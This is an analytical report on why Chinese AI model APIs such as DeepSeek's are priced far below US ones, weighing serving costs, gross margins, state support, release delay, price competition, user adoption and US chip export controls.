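Part of R1's low price was a discount for slow service. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) found that customers of DeepSeek's own service waited many seconds for the first token and then received about 25 tokens per second. DeepSeek also limited R1 to 64,000 tokens of text at a time, one of the smallest limits among the major hosts. Some other hosts charged the same price with a much shorter wait, while Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much and began its answers 25 seconds sooner. Zhou and colleagues believe DeepSeek accepted slow service to keep most of its chips for research. Anthropic was also short of chips and, like DeepSeek,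 used larger batches, which slowed Claude 4 Sonnet by 40% to about 45 tokens per second, but it didn't charge DeepSeek's prices.

The cost of serving a model also depends on hardware and software. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, the cost of serving V4 Pro at one fixed speed ranges from $1.41 on one Nvidia system to $5.92 on another. MiniMax M3, which has about a quarter as many parameters, costs $0.16 on the first system. SemiAnalysis also reported that software work alone made V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release.

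### DeepSeek's 545%

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* puts the day's cost at $87,072, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, its revenue that day would have been $562,027.

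DeepSeek's theoretical profit was 545% of its cost, equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%. Many reports called the 545% a profit margin, but a gross margin is a share of revenue and can't exceed 100%. DeepSeek's actual margin was lower because V3 was cheaper than R1 and many users paid nothing, as ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* explained. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* incorrectly describes the theoretical daily revenue of $562,027 as what R1's API earned on an average day.

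R1's list prices were about nine times the serving cost for uncached input tokens and seven times for output tokens. Each server of eight chips handled about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. At $16 an hour per server, serving a million input tokens cost about $0.06 and serving a million output tokens cost about $0.30.

DeepSeek reached these costs by spreading the experts over many machines, which allowed larger batches, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek also moved machines to research at night, when fewer customers were using them. Leaving those machines idle would raise the cost per token.

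### Margins in China and the United States

The Standard, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. This is close to the theoretical margin.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that under this pricing rule, equipment that lasts five years would earn six times its cost, for a gross margin of 83.3%. If the equipment lasted only three years, the margin would be 72%.

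DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) carried its report in July. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, notes that the rule matches the 545% figure, but a forger could have looked up that figure. The 82.9% figure is better evidence that the transcript is genuine, because The Information published it a month after the leak.

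The margin also shows that DeepSeek probably didn't raise prices in August to stop a loss. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports increases of as much as 1,100%, for V4 Pro's cached input. Higher prices at peak hours suggest that DeepSeek was short of capacity. However, the margin is a seven-month average, which could hide a thinner margin after the price cut in May.

Other Chinese companies earn much less on each token. UBS estimated API gross margins of 20% to 40% for Chinese providers, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax reported margins near the bottom of that range.

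| Company | Period | Gross margin | Revenue ÷ serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, API only | Jan–July 2026 | 82.9% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek, whole company | Jan–July 2026 | 44.6% | 1.8 |
| Z.ai, API only | Jan–June 2026 | 24.6% | 1.3 |
| MiniMax, whole company | Jan–June 2026 | 17.9% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, whole company | Jan–Mar 2026 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, whole company | 2026, expected | 63% | 2.7 |

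The figures for DeepSeek and the US companies come from The Information. The others come from Z.ai's and MiniMax's reports, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

DeepSeek's margin may be higher partly because it owns its chips, while a company that rents them also pays for the owner's profit. MiniMax had only $1.6 million of property and equipment at the end of 2025, so it must have rented nearly all its computing power. Its margin also isn't rising steadily. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) put it at 25.4% for all of 2025.

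Z.ai also reported that its serving cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year and that its average API price had roughly doubled. These claims are hard to reconcile with its margin, because together they would imply a rise from the 18.9% it reported for 2025 to about 92%. The fall in cost may have come late in the period or applied only to some of its chips, so the gross margin is the safer number to use.

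Differences in average margins explain a factor of two at most, far less than the eightfold or thirtyfold ratios between some list prices. If all four companies had the same serving costs, Anthropic's prices would be about twice Z.ai's (2.7 ÷ 1.3) and 50% higher than DeepSeek's, using DeepSeek's company-wide margin. OpenAI's prices would be about 25% higher than Z.ai's and slightly lower than DeepSeek's.

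Averages can hide large differences between models, though. In early 2025 OpenAI charged nearly 14 times as much for o1 as for o3-mini, even though o3-mini scored higher. Serving cost is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Du argues that R1's low price showed that market power had kept reasoning models expensive. This may be right about o1, but R1's price alone doesn't prove it, since R1 may have been cheaper to serve. The whole-company margins also include the cost of free users, so US companies' API margins may be higher than the table suggests.

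In the part of the transcript that The Low Down published, Liang told investors that US companies take cost control less seriously because they don't have to keep costs down. He also said that China has far too many companies building models for any of them to make windfall profits.

### Losses and state support

People who call Chinese prices subsidized may mean that a company sells tokens for less than it costs to serve them, or that its prices cover the cost of serving but not of research. Each new customer adds to the company's loss in the first case but reduces it in the second, where the company may break even if it grows enough.

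Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek appear to sell their models above cost and lose money on research, based on their 2026 accounts. Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research in six months, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and took in $117 million. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in seven months on revenue of 475 million. All three had positive gross margins. The closest any of them came to selling below cost was in the first half of 2025, when Z.ai's API had a gross margin of about zero. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, after the launch of V2, that the company priced slightly above cost.

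Investors have paid for most of these losses. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026 from Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others, and Liang put in about 20 billion of it himself, according to Beliūnas. MiniMax raised about HK$15.9 billion in July from new shares and convertible bonds.

Evidence of state support is thin. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", but ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, and he was trying to convince them that he would be careful with money. MiniMax reported $8 million in net other income and gains, against serving costs of $96 million, so any cash grants recorded there are unlikely to explain much of its low pricing. Cheap computing from a local government would be harder to see because it would only show up as a lower serving cost.

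Cheaper electricity can't explain much of the price gap, although UBS counts it and cheaper data centers among the Chinese advantages. If an H800 and its share of the cooling use 1.3 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 13 cents an hour. DeepSeek assumed a total rent of $2 an hour per H800, so even free electricity would have reduced its serving cost by only about 7%.

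UBS also estimates that leading Chinese providers run their chips at more than 70% utilization, compared with an industry average of 40% to 50%. If that is right, better scheduling reduces their cost per token by about a third, which is more than they would save if electricity were free.

### What other hosts charge for the same model

Open weights allow a more direct test of whether subsidies explain DeepSeek's low price, because US companies can run the same model. If they can sell it at DeepSeek's price using chips and electricity bought in the United States, then Chinese subsidies for running models can't be the whole explanation.

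Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine hosts. The table shows DeepSeek and three US companies, with prices per million tokens and the 7:2:1 blend.

| Host | Input, cached input, output | Blended price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15, $0.003, $0.60 | $0.09 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.30, $0.006, $1.20 | $0.18 |
| DeepInfra, regular | $0.20, $0.006, $0.60 | $0.10 |
| DeepInfra, promotion | $0.14, $0.004, $0.42 | $0.07 |
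| Fireworks AI | $0.22, $0.007, $0.66 | $0.11 |
| Baseten | $0.30, $0.03, $1.20 | $0.20 |

A customer who used DeepSeek's API evenly through the week would pay an average of $0.11 for V4.1 Flash. DeepInfra charges about 6% less without its promotion, and Fireworks charges about 3% more. Baseten charges more than either, but still only about a seventh of the blended price of GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the difference in token price between V4.1 Flash and Sol therefore remains when both sellers are American.

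The test has limits. Hosts may be losing money to attract customers, and their accounts aren't public. Some seem to copy DeepSeek's prices instead of setting prices based on their own costs. Novita and Telnyx charge exactly DeepSeek's peak rates all day, and Telnyx accepts only 64,000 tokens at a time instead of a million. Hosts can also save money by running slower or compressing the model. The catalog also wrongly dates two of the listings to August, before the model came out.

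The comparison also covers only serving the model, not the research behind it. Hosts don't pay for that research when a model is open, so if the Chinese state had paid for DeepSeek's research, US hosts would also benefit.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is Chinese and open, but it isn't cheap to serve. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, 6.5 times as many as V4.1 Flash uses for each output token and 13 times as many as for each input token.

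*The Price of Intelligence* estimates K3's serving cost from a test by Openzeka, an Nvidia distributor. One server with eight B300 chips processed 4.05 million input tokens and as many output tokens in an hour. If each chip rents for $8.99 an hour, processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens costs about $17.70. Moonshot charged $18 for the same amount, so a small host renting chips at that rate would barely break even.

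Moonshot's own costs are probably much lower than Openzeka's. On DeepSeek's 2025 figures, a million tokens of input and a million of output cost about $0.36 to serve, roughly a fiftieth of Openzeka's cost. K3 uses 2.8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's R1, and Openzeka's B300 chips cost 4.5 times as much to rent as DeepSeek's H800s, which together explain a factor of about 13. That leaves a factor of about four, and the unexplained gap is probably larger because B300s are faster than H800s. A likely reason for this gap is that Openzeka used a single server, while DeepSeek spread its models over many.

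K3's price reflects its position among competing models as well as its cost. Employees of Chinese AI companies told LatePost, the Chinese publication behind *The Price of Intelligence*, that most of the companies first choose a position among competing models and then set a price to match. DeepSeek and Xiaomi instead start from their costs. K3, which Moonshot priced close to the top US models, fits the usual pattern.

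### Model design, training costs and distillation

Du tried to separate the effect of better design from that of cheaper inputs, such as chips and power. He compared GPT-4.5, which cost about $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost 63 times less, at $5.4 million. V3 needed 115 times less computation, and Chinese and US companies paid about the same per unit of computation. Du concludes that better design, rather than cheaper inputs, explains the lower cost. However, his data cover at most 18 models, so he could have missed a modest difference in input prices. The data also cover the cost of training models, while customers pay for running them.

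Du also attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs since 2020 to better software and design, and −0.9% to hardware. The 103.7% is the residual left after subtracting the inputs he measured. Because he uses list prices, a lower profit margin would raise the residual just as a better design would. The estimate also describes a change over time, not the gap between countries. *Position* does not infer costs from list prices because nobody has adjusted them for quality, speed, context length, caching or subsidies.

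Another proposed cause is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies save on research by training on US models' answers, they have less to recover from customers. This matters only if research costs affect prices, and DeepSeek's ten-month rule excludes them. Du found that a model that cost 1% more to train had a 0.43% higher price, so a 63-fold difference in training cost would go with a sixfold difference in price. After he adjusted for differences between companies, the estimate fell to 0.13%, which would reduce the sixfold price difference to 1.7-fold.

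Distillation could still reduce prices indirectly if it lets a smaller model reach the same ability, because smaller models cost less to serve. It could also save money on training data. Liang told investors that labeling costs as much in China as in the United States, that DeepSeek couldn't afford to spend as much on it as US companies, and that half of its core researchers were labeling data themselves. A company in that position would save a lot by using another model's answers, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek did so, or how much it would have lowered the price.

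## What the price gap is taken to show

A low price can reflect low serving costs, a thin margin or both, so the price gap is weaker evidence than people often assume. In 2026 commentators used it to argue that China had caught up with the United States, that Chinese models were forcing US prices down, that low prices would win users, and that US chip export controls had failed.

### Has China caught up?

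When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Gordon (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese models were competitive with US ones on capability and "far superior on price". A million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a ratio of about 57. But Fable was a much better model, so part of that ratio reflects the difference in quality rather than how cheaply DeepSeek could operate.

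AI of any fixed ability gets cheaper over time. A company that reaches that ability later can charge less than the first company did, even if the two have identical costs. Suppose the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor g each year, and a Chinese company is L years behind. By the time it matches an older US model, the going price for that ability is 1/g^L of what the US company first charged. If the newest US model sells at that original price, then:

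Price ratio from delay alone = g^L

With g = 10 and L = 0.5, the ratio is about 3, with no Chinese cost advantage at all.

The best evidence on L comes from comparing open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models caught up on benchmarks within three to six months. Some of those open models were American or European, so this is only a rough guide to the Chinese lag. The true lag may also be longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks seem to miss many of the best improvements in closed models.

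Estimates of g vary much more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three benchmarks at prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On a set of hard science questions, the estimate was 5.3, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models on that test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year. Benchmarks may overstate the decline, since small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on them than in other work, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

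The newest estimate, from *The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (Zhu, 2026; unrelated to the LatePost article of the same name), is far lower. Zhu matched list prices to an ability scale built from benchmark scores. At constant ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which makes g about 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the scale give 1.4 to 2.4. Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, whereas the delay calculation requires the cheapest model at each level. But averaging alone does not explain the disagreement, because even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

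The table gives the ratio that delay alone would produce.

| Annual fall in price (g) | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 13 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 31 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 31 |

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost 30 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If DeepSeek was a year behind and g was 10, delay explains a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 3 would come from lower costs or thinner margins. For delay to explain the whole ratio, DeepSeek would have to have been about a year and a half behind at g = 10, or more than two years behind at g = 5.

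The formula also holds the cost of the top US model constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If that cost rises by a factor h each year, the ratio becomes (g × h)^L. With a six-month delay, the ratio in cost per task would be about 4 (if g = 5 and h = 3) to 13 (if g = 10 and h = 18).

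Large price ratios can occur between models from a single US company. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) quoted a comparison of two OpenAI models with the same index score. GPT-5.4, the flagship in March, cost about 13 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna did after its July price cut. Because OpenAI sells both models, this ratio isn't evidence that one company has lower costs than another. However, competition from DeepSeek may have helped cause the July cut, so the example may partly reflect Chinese influence.

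Delay doesn't explain the whole price gap, because the low prices that US hosts charge for V4.1 Flash suggest that the model really is cheap to serve. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open models also held much of the low- and mid-cost part of the price-performance frontier in November 2025, while closed models held most of the top. But DeepSeek publishes its weights and describes its designs, so competitors can copy what makes its models cheap. By November 2026, US models had matched or beaten the Chinese ones on cost per task. Showing a lasting Chinese advantage would require a ratio well above 1 between equally able models over several generations, preferably on private tests.

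### Are Chinese models forcing US prices down?

Many journalists thought cheaper Chinese models were pushing US companies to cut prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that US companies were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Chinese ones. Liu (2026) made the claim in the headline *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. When DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75% in May, Techzine's *DeepSeek puts downward pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google pricing* predicted the same effect.

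The strongest case is OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price. The cut came only three weeks after launch, while price cuts often take months, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the announcement, and Woolf pointed out that at its old price Luna would have lost to V4 Pro on that chart. He also argued that no company cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure.

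OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead attributes the cuts to efficiency. The company's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite low-level software, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and to run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient.

These savings are too small to explain the cut. Even if they are separate and both apply fully to Luna, they reduce its serving cost by only about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). At a constant margin, Luna's input price would have fallen from $1 to $0.70, but OpenAI cut it to $0.20. With only those savings, the new price would cover serving costs only if Luna's original gross margin was above 71%. OpenAI's company-wide margin was 39% early in the year. So either Luna began with an unusually high margin, or OpenAI had larger savings that it didn't quantify, or it was willing to sell Luna at a loss.

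OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model by 20% and left the price of Sol, its largest, unchanged. A general fall in serving costs would probably have lowered all three prices. Luna's price fell the most, which is what competition from cheap models would cause.

US companies also faced price competition from each other. In June, before K3 and Luna were released, OpenAI was considering large price cuts in response to possible cuts by Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026). Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) listed low-priced July releases from Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division alongside the Chinese ones, and called Anthropic the clearest holdout.

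Anthropic soon gave way on price. On 10 August it made the launch discount on Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, and in September it released the cheaper Opus 5.5 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Woolf called this a clear "tit-for-tat" between the two companies. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing power to serve, which is a more plausible explanation for a 20% price cut than for an 80% one. The case for DeepSeek as the main cause of the later cuts is also weaker because OpenAI reduced Sol's price on 21 August, about a week after DeepSeek announced that it would raise its own prices.

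Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition and technology on prices by comparing all models with open ones, which any host can sell and so should carry small markups. On the science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones, so competition added little. On competition mathematics, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, so shrinking margins could explain much more of the decline. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and the data end before the 2026 price war.

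Chinese pressure therefore probably explains much of Luna's price cut, and less of the cuts to Sol and Opus. OpenAI's margins on each model before and after the cuts would be much better evidence than the announcement dates.

The threat to US revenue is harder to establish. A price cut reduces revenue only if customers don't buy enough extra tokens to make up for it. Woolf reported that at Vercel, a cloud company that routes requests to many models, the average price per token fell to 43% of its April level by October, but total spending rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Interconnects expects OpenAI and Anthropic to become part of a profitable oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models create more value overall but spread it among many companies. This forecast would fail if customers moved their most expensive work to cheap models.

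### Will low prices win users?

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues in Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?* that agents will mostly run on the cheapest adequate model because they use so many tokens. He reports that in one test of 657 office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 cost nearly $1,000, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 $270 and DeepSeek V4 Flash $14. V4 Flash completed fewer tasks correctly than its competitors, which might keep some customers from switching despite its lower price.

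Most of the evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed 80% of its tokens in 2025, although they cost six times as much as open models on average, and earned over 95% of the revenue. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that a year later open models had 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter could classify as open or closed. Gordon reports that Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter in one week of July.

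*How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for US models in a week when the total was 27 trillion. The other 41% of tokens belong to neither group, so the count probably covers only the most popular models. Yang also says that Claude Opus cost over 170 times as much as DeepSeek's V3.2, using an output price of $75 for Opus. At the $25 that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8 a few weeks later, Opus costs 60 times as much.

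Several US companies have described switching to Chinese models. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that the AI assistant company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and said this saved millions of dollars. DoorDash gives "lower-level" coding work to Kimi, Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. The chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM, but in another statement, which Tunguz quotes, Coinbase claimed only that costs stayed roughly flat in some cases while usage grew. These are the companies' own accounts, and companies that tried a Chinese model and went back have less reason to announce it.

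OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It handled just under 1% of spending on model use in 2025. Yang estimates that it processed about 3 trillion tokens a day in the spring of 2026, while Google's Gemini models alone processed about 14 trillion a day through their API at the end of 2025. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, so they are more open to cheap alternatives than a company with a contract at OpenAI or Anthropic.

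Token shares also overstate cheaper models' share of revenue, because a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one. At the sixfold price difference of 2025, open models with 69% of the tokens would earn only about 27% of the revenue. Liu reports a similar split for August 2026, when eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models were Chinese but Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Not all of the revenue from open models goes to their developers. Airbnb told Gordon that it runs its Chinese models through US service providers, so it pays those companies.

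Nagle and Yue compared closed models with open ones that were cheaper and better on benchmarks, and estimated that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, poor information and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons so many customers kept paying more, but they can't separate the effects of these with their data. Nagle told Eastwood that concerns about reliability, regulation and security could be valid, and that rebuilding software around a new model costs money, which the estimate leaves out. He also said that, contrary to a common fear, a company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't send its data to the developer.

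The savings estimate depends heavily on benchmarks. If closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, some of the $24.8 billion is what customers paid for better work. The estimate also scales up from a marketplace with under 1% of spending. Politics may slow adoption further, since Congress was investigating Airbnb's and Cursor's use of Chinese models in July 2026. A stronger test of whether low prices win users would be to track large companies' total spending and check whether they stay with the cheaper model after a year.

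### Have US export controls failed?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Gordon says China achieved cheap, capable models despite the controls, and suggests the controls may even have lowered prices by forcing Chinese companies to get more out of weaker hardware. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, points to the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. He told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began. Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter AI Proem, said that shortages of computing power, money and talent had made Chinese companies careful with their resources.

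Other analysts think the controls still hold China back. Venkat Somala and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI expect Huawei's AI computers to improve substantially by 2030, but conclude that the controls limit its most important ways to scale up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports Ben Cottier's estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Two data centers are too few to measure the gap between the countries, but there are other signs that computing capacity is scarce in China. Colville reports that in March 2026 Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent raised the price of cloud computing by around 30% within ten days, while demand for AI in China exceeded the supply of chips. DeepSeek's peak-hour surcharge also suggests scarcity.

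Low token prices can't settle this dispute. A shortage of chips tends to raise prices and an efficient model tends to lower them, so a low price may only mean that efficiency had the larger effect. Price also doesn't show how much computing a company can do. A company with few chips can sell tokens cheaply and still be unable to serve many customers or train a larger model, and the controls were meant to limit both. The low prices of US hosts aren't evidence about China's supply of chips either, since those hosts can use chips that China can't buy.

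Testing the claim that the controls spurred efficiency requires a comparison with what Chinese companies would have done without them. These companies had other reasons to economize, including fierce competition at home and less money than their US rivals. US companies, which can buy the best chips, also worked hard to reduce serving costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms lowered the price of a given ability about threefold a year, but they don't separate Chinese from US developers in their sample of open models. The claim would be more convincing with evidence that Chinese models improved faster than US ones after 2022, especially at companies with the fewest chips.

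Cheap domestic chips are also weak evidence about the controls. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. That saves money only if the ten chips together do enough extra work over their lifetime to cover the added electricity and networking costs. Better evidence would be how much computing power Chinese companies can use, and whether their lag behind the best US models is growing or shrinking.
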